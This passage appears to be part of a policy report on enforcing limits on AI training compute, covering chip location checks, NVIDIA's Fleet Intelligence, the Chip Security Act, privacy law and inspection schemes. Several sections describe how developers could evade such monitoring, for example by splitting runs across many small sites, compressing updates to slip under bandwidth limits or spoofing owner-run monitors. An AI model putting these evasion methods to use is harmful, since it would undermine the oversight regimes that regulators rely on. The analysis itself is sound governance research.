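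A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because network congestion, indirect fibre routes and the time the chip takes to sign its answer all add delay. Ten milliseconds of congestion would add 1,000 kilometres to the possible distance. Regulators would need landmark servers close to the main datacentres, and could narrow down a chip's position by combining distances from several of them. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a scheme like this would cost less than $1 million, which is small by the industry's standards.

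However, if the owner of a chip in Shenzhen extracts its secret key, a small computer in Singapore can respond in its place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* suggests recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Feldgoise summarised in the interview with Tavenner. They judged physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which uses timed messages, met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security.

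They then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each of these two methods would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar in any scenario. CSET still recommends a small number of inspections as a supplement, according to its *Export Controls* page. An inspector can follow up a suspicious reply and look at a chip that has stopped replying.

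According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A reply would have to arrive within about a third of a millisecond to place a chip within that distance. The check also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia would pass. CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter, and says preventing all of it would be impossible.

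Locating a chip to within twenty miles (32 kilometres) is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, which is what export officials want to know. A domestic moratorium needs more precise locations, because a circle with that radius covers twice the area of Greater London. A developer could move sixteen chips from a declared datacentre to an office across town, and the timing of their replies might hardly change.

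A more useful check might be for systems to constantly confirm each other's presence, as an engineer describes in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This would show that the systems were still together but not exactly where they were, and a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. A signal takes about a millionth of a second to travel 100 metres of cable and back, so chips in one building could in principle detect from the longer delay that another had moved across town. The owner could still claim that the missing chip had broken down, and an inspector would have to ask to see it.

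### NVIDIA's tracking service

The largest working system of this type is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which was optional for all customers when it launched in 2025. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* relays a Reuters report that the software can work out which country a chip is in from the delay in its communications with NVIDIA's servers. According to NVIDIA, the service continuously monitors the GPUs, the server and the network, and checks the integrity of each GPU's firmware and settings once a day.

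On 30 November NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Earlier in November the US Commerce Department had begun to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. An executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. The executive did not yet know whether this would slow business, but said the reseller would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence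 if it helped customers get approval.

NVIDIA says the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which is a lot for a voluntary scheme. NVIDIA had made about 60% of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, or some 9.4 million H100-equivalents. If the 100,000 GPUs were all B200s, they would equal 225,000 H100s, or little more than 2% of NVIDIA's total.

The new requirement should raise that figure, though it is hard to tell by how much. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not said when the rule starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to companies that refuse. American cloud companies do not have to join, and neither do foreign universities, which Kondi identified as one route into China. The service does not work with the A100 or older chips. It works with the H100, but can obtain signed proof of a chip's identity and condition only from the newer Blackwell and Vera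 Rubin generations.

NVIDIA can still put pressure on cloud companies that want next year's chips, because they have to stay on good terms with their supplier. It has much less influence over a buyer who needs only one shipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Fleet Intelligence only observes, so NVIDIA could not use it to switch off a chip that turned up in China, although the data might help investigators work out how the chip got there. Huang (2026) said in his written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company could stop smuggling alone.

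### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025 that would require a way to verify where advanced American chips are after export. As drafted, it would accept on-site inspections, company statements or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

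Foster is not a neutral source, but NVIDIA's announcement less than three weeks later makes the story easier to believe. A company would be unlikely to impose location checks on its own customers if it thought they could not work. The industry's objection is stronger when applied to tracking every chip at every moment against the owner's wishes, which is much harder than checking once a week that a cooperative customer's new chips are in the right country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location reveals little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China.

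The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws and supports the bill, says that companies would hold the location data and would alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. No agency would receive a live feed, which the fund offers as an answer to fears of surveillance. The bill would therefore not give a regulator a real-time picture of the world's chips.

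Shao (2026), in a law journal, supports the bill's aim but finds its wording ambiguous and its enforcement too weak. Shao also warns that the bill could harm the American chip industry without achieving its security goals. The bill has not become law. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security measures that senators might add to the annual defence bill. If they leave it out, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

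Even if the bill passes, it covers exports and would do little to find chips inside the United States, which a domestic moratorium would require. Next year Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. If the chips enforced those licences themselves, as in the offline licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, an undeclared chip would stop working when its licence ran out, and nobody would have to find it. The millions of chips sold before then would keep working as they do now.

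## Privacy, trade secrets and state power

A register of chips combined with live readings would show a government what companies, universities, armed forces and some private citizens were doing with their computers. Anyone who broke into the government's systems could see the same thing. The potential harm depends on how detailed the readings are and whose machines they cover.

### What the readings give away

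The nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari use contain no text, images or model parameters, but a rival could still learn a lot from them. For example, they might show that a company ran a training job on 10,000 H100s for sixty days. At 40% of peak speed, that job would have used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the memory readings also suggested that the model had 100 billion parameters, the rival could use the formula compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens to estimate that it was trained on roughly 35 trillion tokens. Leading developers often keep all of these figures secret.

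Finer measurements can identify a model's design. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues tested whether timing measurements made by one program could reveal what another program on the same GPU was doing. They identified which of 20 common image-recognition designs the other program was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4% (the score falls when a classifier misses cases or mislabels them). Changing the training images barely affected the score. Other jobs running on the chip reduced the average to 73.7%, and to about 50% in the worst case. But picking one design out of 20 known ones is much easier than reconstructing a secret one, and the researchers recovered no parameters or training data.

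Electromagnetic signals can reveal more. In 2024 researchers at North Carolina State University used them to identify, with more than 99% accuracy, the type and size of each layer in models running on a Google Edge TPU, a small chip for devices such as cameras. Another project, BarraCUDA, recovered parameters from small NVIDIA Jetson boards. Both teams held a sensor very close to one small chip, so their results do not show that anyone could copy a frontier model from a datacentre's power supply. Even so, the results give operators good reason to care who owns the sensors in their buildings.

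A regulator can limit such leaks by collecting no more detail than it needs. The auditor, for example, needs only a small fraction of the readings the power probe takes, and equipment at the site could discard the rest.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that chips already transmit extensive data about temperature and power, so adding a location check would require little technical change. This is a fair reply to engineering complaints, but it does not address the privacy objection. The data now goes mostly to the owner's staff or cloud company, and an owner who trusts them may not trust a government.

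### Commercial and military secrets

Patterns of use can be as sensitive as designs. If thousands of a company's chips switch from training to inference, a rival could guess that a new model is about to go on sale. If its inference chips fall idle, an official with access to the readings could sell the company's shares before anyone else learned that demand was weak. Sending the readings to a chip manufacturer creates another conflict of interest. Amazon and Google rent out NVIDIA's chips and also design competing ones, so NVIDIA could learn how busy its rivals' datacentres are.

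Trade-secret law allows a regulator to collect this information but limits how the regulator can use or disclose it. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and has been reasonably protected by its owner. The directive does not override laws that require companies to give information to public authorities, and the AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. In the United States, federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, that the government may owe compensation if it reveals trade secrets after promising confidentiality.

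These rules fit periodic reports from AI companies well, but are less suited to a live feed. A pesticide company chooses which documents to put in its application and can mark the confidential parts, whereas a chip would send its readings automatically. Compensation is also little use to a company whose secrets have reached a foreign intelligence service.

Governments have more to hide, since a sudden rise in computing at a weapons laboratory could reveal a new project, even without any data about the work itself. Removing names does not always prevent this kind of exposure. In January 2018, analysts noticed that an anonymous world map of exercise routes, published by the fitness app Strava, showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan because soldiers had jogged around them.

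The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that the United States, China, Russia and other powers would not trust each other enough to pause AI, and would not want to expose their most advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. The group draws on its own attempts to promote a neutral international body that would identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that the obstacle was getting rival states to commit to such a body, especially if they might have to share data, rather than working out what to do.

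States have sometimes accepted intrusive checks on their most sensitive weapons. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia agreed to as many as 18 on-site inspections a year and to exchange telemetry from up to five missile launches. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired this February. So governments can agree to monitoring despite their need for secrecy, but they can also stop cooperating when relations deteriorate.

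The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another way to protect secrets, called managed access. Before inspectors enter a room, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers. Logging off the computers would defeat a compute inspection, because those are what the inspectors need to examine. The host also needs some warning to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the American bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which would give owners time to move incriminating equipment.

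The CAIS Action Fund points out that the bill's option of in-person audits would suit sites that are permanently offline. Exempting military sites entirely would be simpler, and the EU's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But Scher and Thiergart expect well-resourced states to be the main cheats under an international agreement, so a treaty that exempted military sites would leave unmonitored some of the places where a prohibited run is most likely.

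Heim and colleagues warn that US government oversight could make it harder for American cloud companies to sell to foreign public bodies. A European health ministry, for example, might move its computing to a local provider if US officials could see when and how heavily it used the American company's chips.

### Homes, universities and the law

In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents of an Illinois city challenged electricity meters that recorded their consumption every fifteen minutes. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that collecting these readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, because the data could reveal what people were doing at home. It rejected the argument that residents had given up their privacy by buying electricity.

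The court nevertheless allowed the meters, judging the search reasonable because the city was collecting the data to run its electricity grid and had no intention of prosecuting anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easily available to the police.

Universal chip monitoring would do worse on both points. Nine counters read once a second would produce 8,100 readings in fifteen minutes, compared with one from a Naperville meter, and the purpose would be to catch people breaking the law. Simple readings from a graphics card reveal less about a household than its total electricity use, which can show when people cook, sleep or go on holiday. But more detailed readings can be intrusive. Kim and colleagues also used their timing method to identify which of 200 popular websites a Chrome browser was displaying, with about 92%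 accuracy. A monitoring program that collected such detailed data on a home computer could record much of what its owner read.

Businesses have some protection from searches, but less than homes. American officials can inspect a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant if the inspection scheme meets certain conditions. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police see hotels' guest records on demand. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. A datacentre owner could therefore argue for a chance to contest a demand before complying.

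Banking is a better precedent for regulators. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. The comparison is close for a cloud company that reports its biggest customers, but weaker for a company that trains on its own chips, because no separate business already keeps the records.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, not companies as such. Readings from a datacentre where thousands of people share a chatbot would not normally count as personal data, but readings from a workstation that a register linked to a particular student or gamer would. A government can require such data by law for a public purpose if the requirement is proportionate.

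The EU's highest court has applied this test strictly. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of almost everybody's calls and internet connections for at least six months. One reason was that the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime. Monitoring every node would cover innocent people just as broadly. The comparison is imperfect because a record of who telephoned whom reveals far more than the temperature of a graphics card, although a register would link that temperature to a name and address.

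Universities raise some of the same privacy concerns as homes and some of the same secrecy concerns as companies. A shared cluster might handle both students' coursework and a medical study, on chips that could also contribute to a prohibited run. Counters would not expose patients' records, but having to declare work in advance would reveal unpublished experiments to officials.

Most of these problems disappear if the law exempts small owners. The MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt nearly every home. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the draft Chip Security Act explicitly excludes consumer hardware. Such exemptions work only if lawmakers can distinguish AI chips from ordinary ones and maintain that distinction.

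### Whether the rules can stop at AI chips

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the separation is an illusion. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Mueller argues that "AI" is only a label for new uses of an existing system of devices, networks, data and software. *It's Just Distributed Computing* compares five AI governance proposals against this system and concludes that they would require control over all four parts. Governing AI would then mean "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would prefer to regulate particular applications, which might mean separate rules for medical software and automated lending.

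MIRI's draft treaty supports part of this argument. It would count chips, restrict the connections between them, require developers to hand over their training data and limit research into better algorithms, so it covers all four parts. But rules on applications cannot replace a moratorium for people who fear what a model might do before anyone uses it. And a rule that applies only above 10^26 FLOP could focus on a few very large chip owners and mostly leave out connections, data and algorithms.

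Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the fullest reply to fears of total control. It defends "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Chip factories, large buyers and datacentres would all have to register and accept inspections. The essay compares this with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, under which manufacturers and pharmacies register with the government and most other people notice nothing. It guesses that the chip industry would go from about as regulated as the average American industry to among the most regulated 5%.

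The comparison with medicines supports a register of chips better than it supports live monitoring. Officials track who holds Xanax, but they don't watch each patient take it. For datacentres that train AI, Plan A goes further than the medicine rules. These datacentres would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they were running.

The essay's case for leaving home computers alone is mainly economic. An H100 costs about $40,000, and ordinary chips, such as the gaming cards described earlier, are badly suited to large training runs. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, training a model of the same ability would take 0.2–0.4% of them after three years. That would still be millions of machines, which would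 be hard to assemble in secret.

One commenter on the Astral Codex Ten essay, who builds home computers from old server parts, fears that chips restricted today will later be sold cheaply second-hand while the limit stays the same. Another predicts that manufacturers will design chips just below the limit, and that regulators will then lower it until it covers nearly everything. The first part of that prediction has already happened under export controls. NVIDIA designed its H20 chip specifically to comply with American limits on sales to China, as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

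Plan A acknowledges that ordinary hardware could eventually become a problem. If production were on course to double, the plan would limit or tax it, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates, these measures would not be needed until the mid-2030s. Several readers doubt that such a redesign is possible, because graphics and AI both rely on multiplying large tables of numbers. NVIDIA tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. It soon released a driver that accidentally removed the limit, and outsiders later found ways to bypass the limit themselves.

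In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a former government adviser on chip export controls, rejects the comparison some supporters of strict limits make between AI chips and uranium. A government can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates, thedavidsj points out, but AI chips are themselves general-purpose tools, so controlling their use means intruding on the users. After months of searching, thedavidsj found no technical way to stop only the dangerous uses while preserving privacy for nearly all the others, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Export controls and identity checks on customers still seem justifiable to thedavidsj.

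This is a strong objection to any law that tries to sort good uses from bad ones. A cap on training runs only has to distinguish them by size, and a regulator can rule out a breach by a small owner acting alone without looking at how it uses its chips. A hundred H100s running at full speed for ninety days can perform at most 1.5 × 10^24 operations, even at 8-bit precision, so their owner could not have reached 10^25 FLOP alone in that time. Chip counts cannot rule out a breach by a large owner, or by several small ones working together. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, published by From the New World, also defends limits on hardware as less intrusive than controls on software or published research. It adds that a count of operations can apply equally to every company, whereas a licensing agency might favour established firms over start-ups.

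### A target and a tool of control

A live map of the world's chips would attract spies, thieves and military planners. A register updated every three months would create much of the same danger, because it would list the datacentres' addresses and datacentres don't move. Satellites already reveal the largest sites. Outsiders would learn most from the map about small sites, warehouses of unsold chips and the work under way at each site.

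Governments could also misuse the system. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) warns of function creep, in which officials extend a technology beyond its original purpose. Its example is facial recognition, which a police force might introduce to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. A government that could switch off chips might use that power against a newspaper's servers or a favoured company's competitor.

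The worst outcome, according to thedavidsj, is a permanent authoritarian state. Whoever controlled the world's computing would have enormous power, which thedavidsj thinks is probably more dangerous than what the controls are meant to prevent. Astral Codex Ten replies that unregulated AI might also concentrate power, in whichever company or government wins the race. Plan A is supposed to spread advanced AI among 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries. The essay admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and drop the rest. Nobody can measure either risk, but a device that only reports computing use gives a government much less power than one that can shut computers off.

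Suspicion of remote control has already damaged trade. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed NVIDIA to resume selling H20 chips to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access. According to Tang, the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that NVIDIA could track its chips and disable them remotely. TRT World quotes the regulator as invoking China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law.

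The regulator's statement also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for less than three months and had made no progress, so even a proposal was enough to cause distrust. If Chinese companies avoided American chips for this reason, they would buy more from Huawei, and an American monitoring scheme would cover less of the world's compute.

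NVIDIA set out its general case against building kill switches and backdoors into chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. Its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and the company argues that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point from which to attack them all. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company does support monitoring and diagnostic software, as long as the user knows about it and consents.

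NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a copy of the keys. Security researchers soon found serious flaws. The best known, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The episode is therefore a warning about evasion as well as hacking, and it applies to any meter that has to work against its owner's wishes.

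NVIDIA's argument is strongest against secret or permanent switches and much weaker against a documented meter that can send readings but cannot receive commands, since a hacker who took it over could not turn off a hospital scanner. NVIDIA has also moved away from relying on consent. It now requires some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, as Martin reported last month, and Huang told senators on 3 December that the company was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government. Chinese regulators will probably see this as confirming their suspicions, even though the software only monitors.

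Some proposals include an off switch. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt any registered datacentre. That would reassure each side that the other could not cheat for long, but it would also let either one shut down the other's hospitals, banks and research laboratories if they relied on those datacentres. By contrast, CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpones telemetry until after a feasibility study.

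### Ways to report less

A regulator does not need to see everything a chip records. Several designs keep most of the data with the operator, but each gives up something that could help catch an evader.

| Design | What the regulator receives | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold-triggered reports | A notice when a site passes a set amount of computing | All activity below the threshold |
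| Processing on site | A conclusion, such as "no training this week" | The readings behind the conclusion |
| Aggregated figures | A total for each site or owner | Timing, and what each chip did |
| Hashed records | Digital fingerprints of records that the operator keeps | The ability to search the records |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof that the operator obeyed a particular rule | Everything the rule does not mention |

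Threshold-triggered reports protect small users best but are the easiest to evade, because a run can be split across sites. In Rahman's 34-site scenario, the chips perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations in total, or about 8 × 10^23 at each site. If sites had to report only after 10^24 FLOP, none of the 34 would have to report. A threshold of 10^23 would catch them, but an office with sixteen busy H100s would also pass it about every six months, whatever work it was doing.

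If the readings are processed on site, a sealed computer runs the classifier and sends out only its conclusion. The regulator then cannot reanalyse old readings when it learns about a new disguise. A local archive that an inspector could open with a court order would solve this cheaply, since ninety days of the nine counters from 2,600 chips would take up less than one terabyte. A greater risk is that the operator extracts the classifier from the computer and studies it, because disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier works are the hardest to catch.

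Aggregated figures suit questions about quantity. A monthly total of chip-hours can show that an owner lacked the capacity for a prohibited run, but averaging over a month removes the short, regular patterns that distinguish training from inference. Sixteen chips used for secret training at a site with 10,000 would account for 0.16% of the total. Aggregation also does little to protect the privacy of an owner with the only datacentre in a region, because the regional total is that owner's figure.

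Hashed records commit the operator to an account of its work without revealing that account. The operator has to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, or an outsider could work out the contents by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. For example, a memory reading in whole gigabytes has only 81 possible values on an 80-gigabyte chip, and a laptop could hash them all instantly.

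As with network taps, the regulator then checks a random sample against the originals. If the operator has falsified 1% of the records and the regulator can recognise a false one, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the operator has falsified only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the regulator would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The regulator also has to decide what to do when an operator claims to have lost the originals.

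Inspectors may have to rerun a job to tell whether the record of it is false. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a registry of what their chips did, and that inspectors use a datacentre both sides trust not to leak secrets to rerun a sample of the jobs. They call this trusted datacentre "a tall order". Two rival governments would have to agree on all of its chips, locks and technicians.

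A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince somebody that a statement is true without showing them the evidence. A company could prove that its chips' signed readings add up to less than 10^25 FLOP without disclosing the total, though no proof can cover a chip that the company left out. Proving something about the training itself takes far more computation. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, needed up to fifteen minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed one piece of text correctly, while the processing itself takes a chip about a second.

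A trusted processor, like the guarantee processor in FlexHEG, is an alternative that needs less computation. Heim and colleagues hope that cloud companies will eventually offer such a service, so that customers can prove what kind of data they trained on or which safety tests they ran. Both sides would have to trust the processor, and a flaw in it could give the regulator false results without leaving any sign.

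Scher and Thiergart also favour a method that reveals almost nothing about the work the chips are doing. Inspectors would put, say, 128 chips in a group with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could send out text but not exchange gradients with other groups. The regulator would need to visit the site but would not have to see any code.

Limiting how much data a group of chips can send looks less secure than it did in 2024. Participants in the Covenant-72B training run each uploaded at most about a gigabyte every 21 minutes, an average of six megabits per second. A group of 128 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens of text a second at about four bytes per token, would need roughly four megabits per second to send that text. A limit set slightly above that could therefore allow training updates too. Incoming updates are larger, so a limit on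 incoming data might work better, although customers who submit long documents also send a lot of data. A limit would also not stop training within the group, where 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

A regulator could combine several of these designs according to the size of the site. Owners of sites above a minimum size might send monthly totals and keep hashed records, and officials would need a court order to obtain the detailed readings. This arrangement would be too slow for the largest sites, which would need continuous on-site processing and an automatic alert. Big companies own most of these sites, so monitoring them this way would intrude little on individuals, but it would expose the most valuable trade secrets if the sealed equipment failed.

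## Enforcing a moratorium without watching every node

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: preventing the misuse of supervised chips, bringing newly made chips under supervision, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Live readings mainly help prevent misuse, so even a regulator with full telemetry would need inspectors, informants and purchase records to find hidden clusters.

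### Gathering chips into monitored sites

MIRI's draft treaty would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. It is the only one of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* to require this. Gathering the chips gives inspectors fewer places to watch and lets them cut power to a whole building if they cannot tell what the machines are doing. This approach needs no special feature in the chip, so it works on chips already sold.

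Enforcing a moratorium without watching every node fails if owners hold chips back. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) predicts that governments will locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the treaty starts. *How to Catch a GPU* is less reassuring. Epoch AI has traced about 78% of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but around a million chips might still be missing. If one developer had them all, which is very unlikely, and each was equal to an H100, ninety days of training at half speed would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

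### Limiting the connections between groups of chips

A regulator could also let chips keep running but restrict the links between groups of them, as Scher and Thiergart suggested. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small working version, supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. They used two servers with two A100s each and a 100-gigabit link between them. Software on each server counted the data passing over the link and reported every 15 seconds. The proposed limit was one megabyte per second, with an alert if more than two gigabytes crossed the link in an hour.

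Ordinary training of two language models sent two to three gigabytes per second between the servers. Generating text sent about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. Video generation also stayed below the limit. The researchers tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, which synchronised the servers only once every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the updates still arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alert. If the regulator had capped traffic at the limit instead of only monitoring it, sending those 100 gigabytes would have taken 28 hours.

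However, the experiment used a basic version of DiLoCo. The Covenant-72B team compressed its updates 146-fold, and the same compression would shrink 100 gigabytes to about 0.7 gigabytes. That is less than the alert allows in an hour and would take under twelve minutes to send at the capped speed. The model in the experiment had only 8 billion parameters, and larger models have larger updates, so a cap would hinder a frontier-sized run more than this one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that better distributed training might stay under the limit. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference.

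They also call their version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the owner's machines. A limiter in network equipment controlled by the regulator would be harder to fool. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds the limit, so the rules would need an exception for that.

The software is attractive because engineers could install it on existing hardware in a couple of weeks, and it reveals only how much data moves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that such blunt controls could make very large models slower and more expensive to train but probably could not ban them. The limits suit a known datacentre whose owner has promised to use it only to serve customers.

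### Inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that inspectors suspect. It works on any hardware, but inspectors have to know where to go. Suppose a developer has hidden chips at 34 sites, as in Rahman's cheapest 10^25 scenario, among a million ordinary commercial buildings. If inspectors visited 1,000 buildings at random, they would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one of the sites.

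*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to stronger methods. Rahman recommends them because one site can contain evidence that exposes the rest of the network. These views are compatible, since inspections work well for following up a tip even though they are a poor way to search a whole country. A developer could still hide the other sites by routing traffic through intermediaries, and MIRI points out that the owner of a single small site could deny doing anything prohibited. Rahman would have inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation, because training runs that use newer methods continue when one site goes offline.

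### Informants

Whistleblower programmes also need no new hardware. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes a parallel scheme for unauthorised training runs.

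How well this works depends on how many people know about the run. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person in a group that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would report it. With ten people, the chance would be less than 10%. MIRI expects a secret distributed run to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. That would be hard to keep quiet, but 34 sites might need only a handful of trusted people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

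Harack and colleagues are sceptical about using informants against governments, because a state can choose loyal staff, hide the project from everyone else and threaten people's families. They assume that whistleblowing can help in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in secret government projects.

### Purchases and intelligence

Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, and that customs officials look for regions importing more chips than their declared sites need. The US State Department already makes similar checks on arms deals under its Blue Lantern programme, before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. An evader could still use shell companies, buy older chips or, in a few countries, make its own.

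Rahman thinks investigators would easily notice a private company in a market economy spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. They would be much less likely to notice a $1.6 million purchase, which is enough to exceed the treaty's limit. Purchase records are least useful against large AI companies, which already own enough chips for a prohibited run. An inspector would do better to count the chips in those companies' datacentres and ask where any missing ones had gone.

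National intelligence agencies can look for hidden clusters in another country without its permission, using spies, intercepted messages, satellites and electricity data. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which would be conspicuous on a power grid. But some naval reactors produce that much, so a government could generate the power off the grid.

A government might even put the cluster under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a government could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents there but would find them very hard to maintain. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and many such faults need a technician to reseat or clean a connector by hand. The project would also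 need large pressure vessels, which few shipyards can build, and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, whose movements others can track. Teague and colleagues think an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, is more likely.

### How Rahman rates the options

Rahman rates six countermeasures against distributed training. The final column of the table is not part of the ratings.

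| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? | Works on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes | Registry yes; location checks only on some |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Yes |
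| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No | Yes |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No | Yes |

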